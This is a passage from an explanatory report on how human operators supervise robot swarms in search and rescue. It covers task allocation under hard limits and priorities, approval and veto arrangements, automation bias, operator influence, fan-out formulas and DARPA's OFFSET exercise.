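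### Hard limits and weighted preferences

The software can trade a weighted preference against something else, but it has to respect a hard limit. Suppose robot 2 cannot reach the school without crossing the ambulance route. If crossing adds a penalty of 1 minute, the plan that sends robot 2 to the school totals 11 minutes, which is still less than the 12 minutes for sending robot 1, so robot 2 crosses. With a penalty above 2 minutes, the software would send robot 1 instead. A hard limit would rule out the crossing however much time it would save.

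Gerkey and Matarić warn that the effects can be "detrimental, if not catastrophic" when the calculation leaves out something that matters to the mission.

Hard limits can also make a mission impossible. If all three robots had to cross the route to reach the school, a strict ban on crossing would leave the school unsearched. The coordinator might allow a crossing if no ambulance were due for ten minutes. The software should therefore report the conflict instead of quietly dropping the school or the ban.

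Temporal logic, which can express the different readings of "school first", can also express prohibitions. Let *r*ₖ mean that a robot is on street *k*, and *a*ₖ that ambulances are using that street. With □ for "always", two ways to write the coordinator's limit are:

$$\Box\,\neg r_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\bigwedge_k \Box\,(a_k\rightarrow\neg r_k)$$

The formula on the left permanently bans robots from street 1. The one on the right bans them from whichever streets the ambulances are using, so it comes closer to meeting the tracking condition, provided that someone enters each change of street into the software. The robots would also need advance warning, because any robot already on the new street would break the rule the moment the ambulances switched.

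*HECTOR*, a system for directing large robot fleets, accepts missions in a restricted form of temporal logic called co-safe, in which a finite series of events is enough to satisfy a formula. A permanent ban does not qualify, because no finite series can show that the robots will never break it. A designer could write "stay off the street until the search is done" instead:

$$\neg r_1\ \mathcal{U}\ d$$

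where *d* means that the search is done. But this formula would let thirty robots block the ambulances on their way home. To prevent that, *d* would have to mean that every robot is back at base.

HECTOR combines such rules with weighted priorities. It compares possible plans by a score, and lower is better:

$$\chi=\max_k T_k+\eta_1\sum_k C_k+\eta_2\sum_m w_m\,\psi_m$$

*T*ₖ is the time when team *k* finishes, *C*ₖ is the cost of its plan, and ψₘ is the number of steps that mission *m* still needs. The operator sets the priority *w*ₘ, while η₁ and η₂ are parameters of the planner.

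If a plan completes every mission, each ψₘ is zero, so the operator's priorities don't affect its score. They affect the comparison between plans only when some are incomplete, for instance because the software plans a fixed number of tasks ahead. If the coordinator needs the school searched by a certain time, a deadline or an ordering rule, both of which HECTOR accepts, expresses that more directly than a high priority.

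### When robots fail or lose contact

If a robot breaks down, the others can take over its task, but the operator's priority must stay attached to that task. Suppose the school has a weight of 2, so robot 1 sets off for it, but immediately breaks down. For robot 2, the school is worth 2 × 3 = 6 and the car park 4, so it goes to the school. If the robots have lost the weight, the school is worth only 3 to robot 2, which goes to the car park instead. Robot 3 goes to the warehouse in either case, so losing the weight leaves no robot for the school, which the coordinator put first.

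Rules about order are harder to preserve, because one robot's task may depend on what another has done. In *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, Whitten, Choi and colleagues extend the bundle algorithm to tasks whose value depends on whether or when robots do other tasks. A robot can bid optimistically, assuming another robot will take the task that must come first, or pessimistically, waiting until one has taken it. Optimistic bidding avoids the wait, but the robot may have to give up its task if nobody takes the earlier one.

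Robots that lose contact can split into groups that each run their own auction. Two groups may then send robots to the same building, and a new priority from the coordinator may reach only one of them. In *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*, Johnson, Ponda and colleagues adapt the bundle algorithm to replanning in real time over a network where messages arrive at different times. When contact returns, the robots can again agree on who does what. But their agreed plan may not reflect the coordinator's latest priorities, since a robot may have calculated a winning bid with an old weight.

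*MoRoCo* (2025) lets an operator set the maximum delay before a robot's discoveries reach them, and choose regions to prioritise or avoid. Robots can also ask the operator to confirm an action.

The robots may be waiting for a person as well as for each other. Peña Queralta, Taipalmaa and colleagues (2020) reviewed the field in *Collaborative Multi-Robot Systems for Search and Rescue* and found that robots could search autonomously but still needed human operators for the rescue. In an example from *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026), a robot plans a difficult task because an old report lists an operator as free to help. When no help arrives, it asks, learns that the operator is busy with another robot, and switches to a task it can do alone, leaving the difficult one undone. If that task were the school, the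 coordinator would need to know.

*Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) tests software that chooses which operator should help a failed robot. Compared with choosing at random, the software raised the team's success rate from 69 to 85 per cent and cut the average length of a failure from 313 to 258 seconds. Random choice is a weak baseline, so the gain over a sensible fixed rule could be smaller.

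A test by Chen and colleagues with physical robots shows that a priority can remain in the plan without interrupting work that has already begun. The mission rules put rescuing casualties before fighting fires. After 420 seconds, a robot fighting a fire detected an injured person, but no robot in its group could perform a rescue. Within seconds, the software assigned the rescue to another group, scheduling it after the fire that group was already fighting. The rescue began at 490 seconds, when that fire was out.

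Finishing with the fire may have been right, since a half-extinguished fire can spread. But "casualties first" leaves unclear whether robots should abandon a fire, and the software resolved this by adding the rescue to the queue. When the operator makes a change, HECTOR likewise preserves tasks that cannot be interrupted. An operator therefore needs to know before a mission which tasks a new priority can interrupt.

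Operators cannot check every reassignment. In an 11-minute simulation with five groups by Chen and colleagues, the software recalculated one group's assignments 43 times, or about once every 15 seconds.

### Questioning and correcting an allocation

HECTOR lets the operator add or cancel a mission, change its deadline or priority, or move chosen robots to a different mission. This last option lets the coordinator send robot 1 to the school without finding the right weight. The screen shows the order of the tasks, the logic formulas and a timeline for each team and robot. In one simulation, 80 robots completed 30 tasks made up of 450 subtasks.

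People often like to decide who does what. In interviews for *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), many participants preferred to assign tasks to robots themselves, while several wanted robots to handle subtasks and repetitive work on their own. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), people shared a set of 14 activities with one robot. All but two preferred the version that let them say who should do what, and they mentioned a greater sense of control. They also did more activities themselves in that version, an average of 8.7 instead of seven. Assigning tasks could take much more effort with thirty robots.

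An operator can question the task assignments that look wrong instead of making every assignment. *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lets people ask why a certain robot is not doing a certain task. The software then works out the alternative plan and explains why it is impossible or how it compares with the current one. In one example, someone had entered an ambulance's speed as 40 metres per second instead of 8. The explanation compared the ambulance with a dump truck and gave both speeds, which revealed the mistake.

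Schneider and colleagues tested this with 22 participants, who checked plans for four robots and seven tasks. The data behind four of the six plans contained deliberate errors. Participants given the new explanations corrected 62.7 per cent of the errors, compared with 29.5 per cent for those given an earlier type of explanation in tables. But three-quarters of the scenarios with the new explanations still ended with at least one error. The new explanations also did not make participants better at judging whether the corrected plan was sound. They were right 18.2 per cent of the time, compared with 22.7 per cent with the tables.

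*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) covers groups that have no central plan and whose members have learned how to act. Users can ask when a task will happen, why it did not happen and what could happen next. The explanations helped users predict the group's behaviour better than a baseline method did.

*Why Not?* (2026), a paper on satellite scheduling, warns that operators who cannot see the reasons for a schedule cannot verify that it respects their priorities. Its software can show which constraints excluded a request and find a change that would allow it. The software then solves the scheduling problem again to confirm that the change works.

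The same kind of answer would suit the rescue coordinator, who could ask why robot 1 is not going to the school. The software could show that sending it there would add two minutes to the total, and that robot 1 would be sent if the school's weight were above 5/3. But the coordinator has to suspect a problem before asking. Showing the expected arrival time at the school beside every proposed allocation would reveal the 7-minute wait without the coordinator having to ask.

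## Dividing decisions between the operator and the machines

Robots still face decisions that the plan did not cover after they have been given their tasks. A drone may pick up voices behind a wall, or a ground robot may reach a door that it could push open. The robots can make such decisions themselves, ask the operator first, or act unless the operator objects.

### Levels of autonomy

In a 1978 report on undersea robots, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten ways to share a decision between a person and a computer:

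1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It acts after a limited time unless the person vetoes the action.
7. It acts and then always informs the person.
8. It informs the person only if asked.
9. It informs the person only if its program calls for it.
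10. It acts without involving the person at all.

In *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, Hussein and Abbass (2018) distinguish a swarm's autonomy, which is the freedom people give it, from what it can do without help. Giving a swarm more freedom than it can handle will lead to mistakes that nobody is watching for, and giving it less wastes the operator's time.

A single level cannot describe a whole system, because the software may do much of one job and little of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore set the level separately for four functions. In the rescue, the settings might be:

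| Function | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The robots film and listen by themselves |
| Analysing it | Software marks sounds that may be voices, and the coordinator can play the recordings |
| Deciding what to do | Software suggests sending two robots, and the coordinator approves or refuses |
| Carrying it out | The two robots find their own way |

Separate settings show where an operator's control may be weaker than it looks. Suppose another system also asks the coordinator to approve every decision, but shows the label "no voices" instead of the recordings. Both systems are at level 5 for decisions, but in the second the coordinator has no way to notice that the analysis is wrong.

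Designers should be careful about using such levels to predict how people will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with an earlier critic that models based on human information processing may not describe operators in complex systems, and that the predictions are often wrong there.

### Approval, veto, plays and preset limits

*Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026) calls a person "in the loop" if the system cannot proceed without their decision, and "on the loop" if it can proceed but they can still change what it does. A person on the loop may intervene in real time, review actions afterwards, or set constraints before the system starts making decisions.

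Four common arrangements differ most in what happens when the operator does nothing.

| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The robot waits | Requests pile up |
| Veto within a time window | The robot acts when the time runs out | Actions can go ahead unread |
| Plays | The group continues the current play | Nobody may have prepared a suitable play |
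| Preset limits | The robots act freely within the limits | The limits may not fit the situation |

Approval and veto can look almost the same on a screen, but they lead to different actions when the operator doesn't respond. If a drone proposes leaving the school to investigate voices next door, the coordinator sees a message and a button under either arrangement. If the coordinator is on the phone and misses the message, the drone stays at the school under approval and leaves it under veto.

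A play is a named, prepared group behaviour that the operator calls and adjusts. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman borrowed the idea from sports teams, whose players know what to do when someone calls a play. An operator might call "search building" and set the building, the number of robots and the time limit. Operators directed robots with plays in a field exercise run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

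*To Swarm or Not to Swarm* tested a similar method with 20 simulated drones searching at sea. Participants either set a route for each drone, assigned areas to the swarm using adjustable templates, or had both methods available. The templates gave the best overall results. With them, participants found more objects, understood the situation better, reported a much lower workload and entered far fewer commands than when they set individual routes.

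Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, warn that plays make the operator's mistakes more serious, because a swarm has no model of the strategy behind a play and so cannot correct a poor choice. Plays also give the operator no influence over low-level behaviour.

Preset limits can cover the area, the time and the kind of action. For example, the coordinator could let robots search the school grounds until four o'clock and enter open rooms, but forbid them to move debris. The robots would then need no further permission to search.

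Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich consider approval virtually impossible in a decentralised swarm, because an operator can hardly follow and influence so many local interactions in real time. The operator can still set limits and review decisions later. They prefer central control for critical missions and state in their abstract that it outperforms the alternatives on every measure. But in their comparison, they rate decentralised control higher for fault tolerance and robust communication, even when central control has backup equipment. The ratings are summaries of trends in the literature, not measurements.

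### Six seconds for each request

If 100 robots each request approval once every ten minutes, the operator receives ten requests a minute and has six seconds for each. With 30 robots, the operator would have 20 seconds for each.

The share of the operator's time that the requests take up is

$$\rho=N\lambda\tau$$

where *N* is the number of robots, λ is how often each robot asks, and τ is the time needed for one decision. If a decision takes five seconds, 100 robots take up 83 per cent of the operator's time. Requests do not arrive at even intervals, so some have to wait. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly five seconds, the average wait before the operator looks at one is

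$$W=\frac{\rho\,\tau}{2(1-\rho)}=12.5\ \text{seconds}$$

If each decision takes 20 seconds, the operator can handle only three of the ten requests that arrive each minute. After half an hour, 210 requests are waiting, and a new one will take 70 minutes to reach the front of the queue.

When robots must wait for approval, too many requests cause delay. When they can act unless the operator vetoes, an operator who needs 20 seconds to judge each proposal will still get through only three out of ten, and the robots will carry out the other seven without review.

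Even six seconds is optimistic, because it leaves the operator no time to watch the mission. Hussein and Abbass cite research showing that people who keep switching tasks respond more slowly and make more errors, and that they can take a long time to recover their grasp of the main task after an interruption.

An operator can most easily keep up with the machines' requests by approving them all, because pressing "yes" takes about a second, while a refusal requires a reason and perhaps an alternative.

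### When approval becomes routine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice without properly checking it against other evidence. Hussein and Abbass cite an evacuation experiment in which people followed a robot's directions to the exit even when the route was roundabout.

Nam, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, observed how people respond to recommendations while supervising a swarm. Twenty participants searched for 100 hidden targets with 32 simulated robots that moved as a flock. Each participant completed three five-minute trials with each of three versions. In the manual version, the participant chose the flock's heading by drawing a line on the screen. In the autonomous version, a search program chose the heading and the participant could only watch. In the mixed version, control could pass between the participant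 and the program.

The mixed version gave the participant time to veto a change of control before the software made it. A warning appeared if the flock had found three or fewer targets in the past 15 seconds. If the poor results continued for ten seconds, the software recommended a change and started a ten-second countdown. When the countdown ended, the software made the change itself, though the participant could immediately reverse it.

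Participants followed 99.18 per cent of the recommendations. This figure probably includes some that they let take effect without acting, since they made an average of 6.5 changes themselves and the software made 5.05.

High agreement also does not prove bias, because the recommendations may have been right. But the search program found 25 per cent fewer targets than people did when each was in control throughout. Participants who followed a recommendation to hand control to the program were therefore, on average, choosing the less effective way to search.

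A better test would include some deliberately wrong requests and count how many of them people approve as the pace increases. Nam and colleagues did not do this, and their participants received far fewer than ten recommendations a minute. The study gives reason to worry about routine approval, but it does not show how many requests are too many.

### Trust and performance

Participants also rated their trust in the swarm during each trial, from −10 to +10.

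| Average result | Manual | Mixed | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 74.3 | 66.4 | 55.6 |
| Trust | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Correlation between trust and current performance | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.14 |

The autonomous version gave people the lowest workload, but they trusted it least and it found the fewest targets. In the foraging experiment by Kolling and colleagues, however, the best programs collected more than the participants did, so the value of human control depends partly on the program it would replace.

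*Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms* (Nam, Walker and colleagues, 2020) found that people tended to judge a swarm by its physical characteristics because they could not clearly see how well it was performing. They trusted the better-performing versions more, but within each version their trust hardly followed how well the search was going. The correlation was highest when participants only watched, which Nam and colleagues regard as a new finding because earlier work had linked more automation to less awareness. Even then, the correlation was 0.14, which accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in trust.

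Operators who are relied on to step in when they feel uneasy may misjudge a swarm by how orderly it looks. They may interrupt a scattered swarm that is finding survivors, or fail to redirect a tidy one that is searching an empty field.

People may also prefer a level of control that doesn't give them the best results. In the game used by Popović and colleagues, novices did best with fully autonomous drones, but only one novice preferred to give no commands. Of all participants, 93 per cent preferred to mark areas for the drones.

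### Adding human judgment to a search

The HARIS simulator lets researchers compare a swarm working alone with one with human help. *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hunt, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a search in which five drones check 12 targets that may be casualties. The drones divide the targets among themselves, and the camera image of each target becomes clearer as a drone approaches. A person can classify the target as "casualty" or "no casualty" before the drone arrives, so the drone doesn't have to finish the trip.

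The score is the number of classifications per minute multiplied by their accuracy. Hunt and colleagues expect a person to raise the score, and they ran the swarm without an operator as a benchmark. They report no participants' scores, so the paper describes a way to measure the benefit of human help but does not show that there is one.

The score could also reward speed over accuracy. Three classifications a minute at 80 per cent accuracy score 2.4, while two a minute at 100 per cent score 2. It also counts missing a casualty as no worse than sending help to an empty room. A rescue service would need to count these errors separately before using the score to decide how much the operator should do.

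### How much influence should the operator have?

In shared control, the operator's input is one influence on the swarm's decision and does not override it. Crandall and colleagues studied this with 100 simulated robots modelled on honeybees looking for a nest. Robots that find a site return to the hub to advertise it, and they advertise better sites for longer. Other robots then visit the advertised sites, and the swarm commits to a site once enough robots support it.

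When the swarm worked alone, 99.5 per cent of its robots committed to the best site in one environment. In another, only 3.3 per cent did, because a fairly good site was close to the hub and the best one lay beyond traps and obstacles. An operator who knew about the best site could help, but one with too much influence becomes a single point of failure, which a decentralised swarm should avoid.

Crandall and colleagues proposed keeping the operator's influence weak. The operator can place virtual attractors, but these soon expire and robots sometimes ignore them, so a distracted operator cannot leave the swarm stuck in one place. The paper did not test this with users.

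In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall later tested different amounts of operator influence with 36 people and 100 simulated robots. One group could place up to eight beacons at once, another could place only one, and a third could place one while software limited how many robots the beacon called. After one to five robots had left in a given direction, the beacon could call no more that way until some came back. This limit would prevent an operator from sending the whole swarm into a trap.

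Each person completed three missions of up to 16 minutes. The map was accurate in one mission, left out the best site in another, and showed the wrong quality for most or all of the sites in the third. The table shows how many of the 12 missions in each condition ended with the swarm choosing the best site.

| Operator's influence | Accurate map | Best site missing | Wrong qualities | Total of 36 |
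|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight beacons | 6 | 8 | 11 | 25 |
| One beacon | 11 | 4 | 7 | 22 |
| One beacon, limited by software | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 |

Without an operator, the swarm chose the best site in 34 per cent of simulations. All three groups did better, with totals of 69, 61 and 50 per cent. The differences between these totals were not statistically significant, but the effect of influence depended on the quality of the map.

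Participants with eight beacons often used them to explore and check the map, which helped when it was wrong. This is encouraging evidence against automation bias, because people did not simply accept what the screen showed when they could easily test it. With eight beacons and an accurate map, however, four of 12 missions ended without a choice. Operators could prevent the swarm from settling by continually placing new beacons.

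Real people did worst with the software limit, which sometimes left them unable to break a tie between two similar sites. In earlier trials where simulated operators updated their view of the sites as robots reported back, the swarm had chosen the best site 63 per cent of the time with the limit, compared with 46 per cent with eight beacons and 42 per cent with one.

These results suggest giving operators less influence when their information is good and more when it is poor. That rule is hard to apply because an operator with a wrong map usually does not know it. With only 12 missions per condition, the results are also too uncertain to support a precise level of influence.

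Giving the operator more influence can do harm even when the operator means well. In a simulation where the operator was unaware of traps around the best site, strong beacons led to the loss of at least 80 per cent of the robots, compared with no more than 21 per cent for weak ones. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2013), in *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms*, likewise found that some human direction helped a swarm in spaces full of obstacles and narrow passages, but too much made performance worse.

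### Autonomy that changes with workload

A fixed division of decisions may work when the operator has little to do but fail when the operator is busy. Hussein and Abbass describe three ways to change the division during a mission. The operator changes the level of autonomy in adaptable systems, software changes it in adaptive systems, and either can change it in mixed-initiative systems, such as the mixed version that Nam and colleagues tested.

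Some adaptive systems respond to the operator's workload. Sensors record signals such as brain activity, heart rate, breathing or eye movements, and software uses them to estimate whether the person is overloaded. If the estimate passes a threshold, the robots take over some decisions, then hand them back when the estimate falls. The aim is to avoid both overload and underload, because people also perform badly when they have too little to do and lose track of the mission.

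Longo cites studies in aviation and human-robot interaction suggesting that adaptive automation can help prevent overload and fatigue. The benefit seems to depend on which task the software takes over. In simulated air traffic control, people performed better when adaptive automation gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed information.

There is less evidence for swarms. The mixed version that Nam and colleagues tested responded to search results, not to workload. Hussein and Abbass write that many aspects of flexible autonomy remain poorly understood, partly because experiments with people are hard to set up. They suggest testing designs on computer models of operators first.

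The shift may also come at the wrong time, because workload is likely to rise when something important happens. If a drone reports voices in the second building, the coordinator's heart rate may jump, and the software could respond by deciding for itself whether to send robots there, even though that decision most needs the coordinator's judgment.

Longo raises further objections. An employer could reuse data collected to detect fatigue when deciding on promotions or discipline, and staff in a hierarchy may not feel free to refuse monitoring. The system also gathers a great deal of information about the operator, who may not know why control has shifted or how the software interprets their body. Software trained on typical people may misread neurodivergent operators and wrongly take decisions away from them.

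His objection about skill concerns the longer term. People develop practical judgment by dealing with difficult cases, so software that takes over when a case gets difficult may leave them less able to handle the next one, though they remain responsible for it. He also cites research linking passive monitoring of swarms to less awareness and less readiness to intervene. The small rise in correlation that Nam and colleagues found does not resolve this concern, since noticing that a search is going badly is different from knowing what to do about it.

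Some of these problems come from measuring the body and would disappear if the software used mission data instead, such as shifting control when more than five requests are waiting. The operator could see the number and understand the reason, and the employer would collect no medical data. But the software would still take over in the busiest moments, so the operator would get less practice with hard cases. Regular training on such cases with the automation turned off could partly make up for this.

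### Which decisions should the operator keep?

Keeping more decisions with the operator can help because a person may recognise a situation that no rule covers. But each additional decision leaves less time for the others, and an operator who approves a hundred actions without thinking has less control than one who considers five.

A designer can start from how much time the operator has. If a careful decision takes one minute and the operator can spend half of each hour on requests, the operator can make 30 careful decisions an hour. A hundred robots that each send a request every ten minutes produce 600 an hour, so only one request in 20 can get a careful decision.

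Those 30 should be the decisions whose consequences are serious and hard to undo, such as sending robots into a room where their weight could bring down the floor on someone. In weapon systems, legal requirements for human judgment may also reserve some decisions for the operator. Within preset limits, robots can make choices that are easy to reverse, such as which corridor to search first. A veto suits decisions in between, if there are few enough for the operator to read each one before the time to veto it runs out.

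This division still depends on someone sorting the decisions in advance. Suppose the coordinator has forbidden robots to move debris because that could bring down a ceiling. A robot then finds a child trapped under a single board in the open schoolyard, where there is no ceiling to fall. If the robot was given only the rule and not the reason for it, it will not move the board.

Recording the reason along with the limit would help. The software could then request an exception from the coordinator when the limit restricts a robot in a place with no ceiling. But the software would have to detect that the reason no longer applies, and the coordinator would have to notice the request among all the others.

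## How many robots one person can supervise

Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can keep working at once, depends on how long each robot can work unattended and how much attention it then needs. A robot can need help without signaling it. It may stop at a pile of rubble, or keep circling a room it has already searched, until the operator gives it a new task.

### The fan-out formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich start from the idea that a robot's performance falls the longer its operator ignores it. Neglect time, *NT*, is how long the robot stays above a minimum acceptable level of performance by itself. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long the operator needs to bring its performance back up, including time spent thinking.

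One full cycle for one robot therefore lasts *NT* + *IT*, and the operator is busy with that robot for *IT* of it. Dividing the whole cycle by the busy part gives the number of robots that would fill the operator's time:

$$FO=\frac{NT+IT}{IT}=\frac{NT}{IT}+1$$

If a robot can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 10. After helping the first robot, the operator has 90 seconds to help nine others before the first needs attention again. The "plus one" in the formula is the robot the operator is currently helping.

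Robots that could work alone for 180 seconds would raise the fan-out to 19, and so would an interface that cut each interaction to 5 seconds. But changing one of these times often affects the other. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that takes instructions as statements in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take the operator so long that the overall demand on their attention goes up.

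Slow robots can also have a long neglect time. If robots stop whenever they meet an obstacle, halving their speed doubles the time before they need help, which again gives a fan-out of 19. But 19 robots at half speed cover slightly less ground than ten at full speed. The task may also limit the number of robots more than the operator does. If only twelve robots fit into the school, a fan-out of 19 has no advantage over one of twelve.

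### Testing the formula

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested the formula by having people search mazes with simulated robots. They gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone was likely to manage, and counted how many were moving on average.

Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by putting a robot in a random place with a random goal and timing how long it made progress. The results were too high because real users stepped in early. They could see a dead end before the robot reached it, and they often did not trust the robot to get around small obstacles. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops or receives another.

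Researchers compared three kinds of robot in mazes with more and fewer obstacles. Eight people raced for prize money in each competition.

| Robot | At an obstacle | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bouncing | Bounces off and keeps trying to get closer to the goal | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Planning | Finds a way around whatever it can sense nearby | 5.1 | 9.1 |

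The same person could thus run five planning robots in one maze and nine in another. The fan-out of the planning robots in the denser maze also fell from 5.1 to 4.0 when a smaller display forced people to scroll. In earlier trials without prizes, some participants made little effort and had a low fan-out, although videos showed that they could easily have done better. A manufacturer's claim that one person can run a certain number of robots is therefore of little use without details of the setting, the interface and the operator.

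Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. The first part should grow with the number of robots, and the second with the variety of situations they are in. In another test, each interaction took somewhat more effort when people had more robots moving.

The basic formula leaves this growth out. If each additional robot adds half a second to every 10-second interaction, the fan-out in the example falls from 10 to between 7 and 8.

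### Waiting for the operator

Robots do not need help at neatly spaced times, and operators do not always notice when they do. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time, *WT*, to the divisor:

$$FO=\frac{NT}{IT+WT}+1$$

With 90 seconds of neglect time, 10 of interaction and 5 of waiting, the fan-out is 90/15 + 1 = 7. Without the waiting, it would be 90/10 + 1 = 10.

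Waiting time has two sources in this formula. A robot may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another, or because the operator has not realised that it needs help. A robot in a queue does not use the operator's time, but the formula treats the wait as a penalty because the robot is performing below the acceptable level. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not as a prediction of how many vehicles a person could actually control.

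Cummings and Mitchell compared four versions of software for supervising drones. They tested them with 12 people, most of them officers or officer trainees, who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes, and the participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. One version showed the schedule as a table and another as a timeline. The third also warned of busy periods ahead and recommended changes. The fourth armed and fired the drones' weapons automatically unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

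Waiting caused by the participant not noticing a problem averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waiting in queues. Including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the version. In the worked example, 29 seconds of waiting would be enough to cause a 67 per cent fall, from ten robots to about three.

The version with automatic firing had the smallest fall, 36 per cent. The version with recommendations did badly in the busier sessions, because participants became absorbed in fixing the conflicts that the software predicted in their future workload and missed problems that already existed.

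Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. Cummings and Mitchell also inferred that participants who did nothing at all while there was a problem had failed to notice it, so anyone who had noticed and was still thinking would have been counted the same way.

Even without any waiting, ten robots in the first example would keep the operator busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. If each robot takes up a tenth of the operator's time, the operator can supervise up to seven robots without exceeding that limit.

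Software can shorten the wait by telling the operator which robots are in trouble. In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis report two experiments with simulated rescue robots that could detect some of their own failures. In the first, operators did better when they saw the whole list of robots with problems than when the software showed them one at a time, in the order the problems came in. In the second, some failures took longer to fix than others, and operators missed fewer victims when the software put the quickest repair first than when it showed the whole list. Putting the quickest repair first could be dangerous if the slowest problem is also the most urgent, as when a robot has found a trapped child and needs the operator to work out a safe way in.

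### How command effort grows

Both formulas assume that the robots are independent and that the operator deals with them one by one. These assumptions fit some commands better than others. Sycara and Lewis distinguish three kinds of command by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, *n*, and describe that growth in the notation computer scientists use for the running time of algorithms.

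| Growth of effort | Example | Actions for 30 robots | Actions for 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, O(1) | Mark an area for the group to search | 1 | 1 |
| In proportion to the group, O(*n*) | Set a route for each robot | 30 | 100 |
| Faster than the group, O(>*n*) | Time the routes so that the robots do not get in each other's way | 435 | 4,950 |

The numbers in the last row assume one check for every pair of robots, or *n*(*n* − 1)/2 checks. Sycara and Lewis set no upper limit for such tasks, because each action can create the need for another. In their example, two robots push a box from different corners. When one pushes, the box turns, so the operator has to move the other to straighten it and then return to the first.

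Fan-out describes the case where an operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots. Adding operators can help in this case because each can take some of the robots. When a command takes the same effort for any number of robots, the time needed to give it doesn't limit the size of the group. When effort grows faster than the number of robots, even a few robots may be too many.

One mission can contain all three kinds of task. In the earthquake rescue, the operator can tell any number of robots to "search the three buildings" with one command. Checking whether each robot has really found a victim takes more time with each added robot. Getting thirty robots through the same school door without a jam would be the hardest of the three to do by hand, so software has to do it.

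Constant-effort commands, which take no more effort for a larger group, can let one person direct a hundred robots, but they give the operator less control over what the robots do. The foraging experiment by Kolling and colleagues showed that this loss of control can occur. Sycara and Lewis point out that such commands work only for fairly simple goals, because designers have already fixed most of a swarm's behaviour.

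### The OFFSET exercise

The largest test of this approach described here was DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET), which held six field exercises, each harder than the last, in mock towns on US military bases. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

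The robots were small ground vehicles and drones that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. They had to find printed markers that stood for civilians, enemies, explosives and pieces of intelligence. Some markers could disable a robot by radio, and the robot then had to go to a "medic" or back to the launch area before continuing. The swarm first gathered information, then located an important target and secured it.

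The commander worked in a room with no view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. Two hand controllers let the commander turn, enlarge and move the model. Robots with the same task appeared as a group in one colour. Pointing at a robot brought up its type, battery level, radio link, current task and planned route. A panel on the left listed the tasks in progress, and one on the right listed hazards and other finds. A voice announced failures. There was no live video, because in earlier exercises the pictures had been poor and robots had lost contact inside buildings.

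The team prepared most of the work before the robots left the ground. It wrote a multi-phase plan, tested it in a simulator and loaded it at the start of the shift. The commander then started each phase with a signal. For a single play, such as surveying the outside of a building, the commander could either choose the robots or let the software pick suitable ones nearby. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback, who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

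"A single human" here means the person who gave the swarm its commands. Other people watched for danger in the field, changed batteries, ran the software that passed on the commands, and revived disabled drones. A team leader also gave the commander instructions, and one team member was responsible for choosing which plans and plays to issue. The study therefore measured how hard it was to pass orders to the swarm more than how hard it was to choose them.

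The figure of 100 robots includes simulated ones. In the measured shifts with one commander, at most about 90 physical robots were in use. One of these shifts began with 118 physical robots, but radio failures kept nearly all of them on the ground. On a day when visitors came to watch, the commander sent out 74 of 91 physical robots in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The team then added 30 simulated robots, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, though not necessarily all at once. Two people commanded the largest measured shift, which had 140 physical and 50 simulated robots.

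### Overload "frequently" or 3 per cent of the time?

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload using a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone that recorded speech, and a meter that recorded noise. Every five seconds, software combined these signals into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload.

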